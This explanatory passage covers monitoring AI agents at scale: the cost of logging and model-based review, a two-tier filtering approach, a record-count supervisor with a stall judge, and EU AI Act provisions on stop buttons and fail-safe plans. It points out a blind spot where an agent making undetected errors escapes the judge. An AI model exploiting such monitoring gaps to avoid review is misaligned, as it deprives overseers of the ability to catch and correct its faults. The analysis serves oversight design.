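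Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that no mature system yet exists for monitoring agents in the numbers that companies deploy. Storing every step is expensive, analysing it with another model adds to the cost, and people still have to review the alerts. They recommend concentrating on the riskiest agents and cite Anthropic, whose filters for policy violations once added 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut the increase to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough one only on what the first check flagged.

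A supervisor could count validated records for all 500 agents and call the stall judge only for those whose count has stayed flat for ten minutes. However, the judge would never review an agent whose count keeps rising while it makes errors the count doesn't detect, such as converting every record with the wrong status code.

Srikumar and Nguyen also respond to the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them. They argue that companies need monitoring for the failures nobody predicted, since restrictions assume that somebody can predict them. This is only partly convincing, because a database account that can't delete records also prevents deletions nobody predicted. The stronger argument for monitoring is that an agent needs some dangerous permissions to do its job.

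### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require a way to stop high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under *Article 14* in the European Commission's text of the Act, the provider must, "as appropriate and proportionate", enable the people who oversee such a system to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article doesn't define a safe state or set a deadline for reaching one. Because it puts a person in control of the stop, it doesn't by itself require an automatic supervisor.

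*Article 15* in the European Commission's text requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", so these plans are optional. *Recital 75*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur. A supervisor that halts a stalled agent would fit that description.

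These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as employment, education and immigration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Moving customer records between two databases would probably not count as high-risk in either category.
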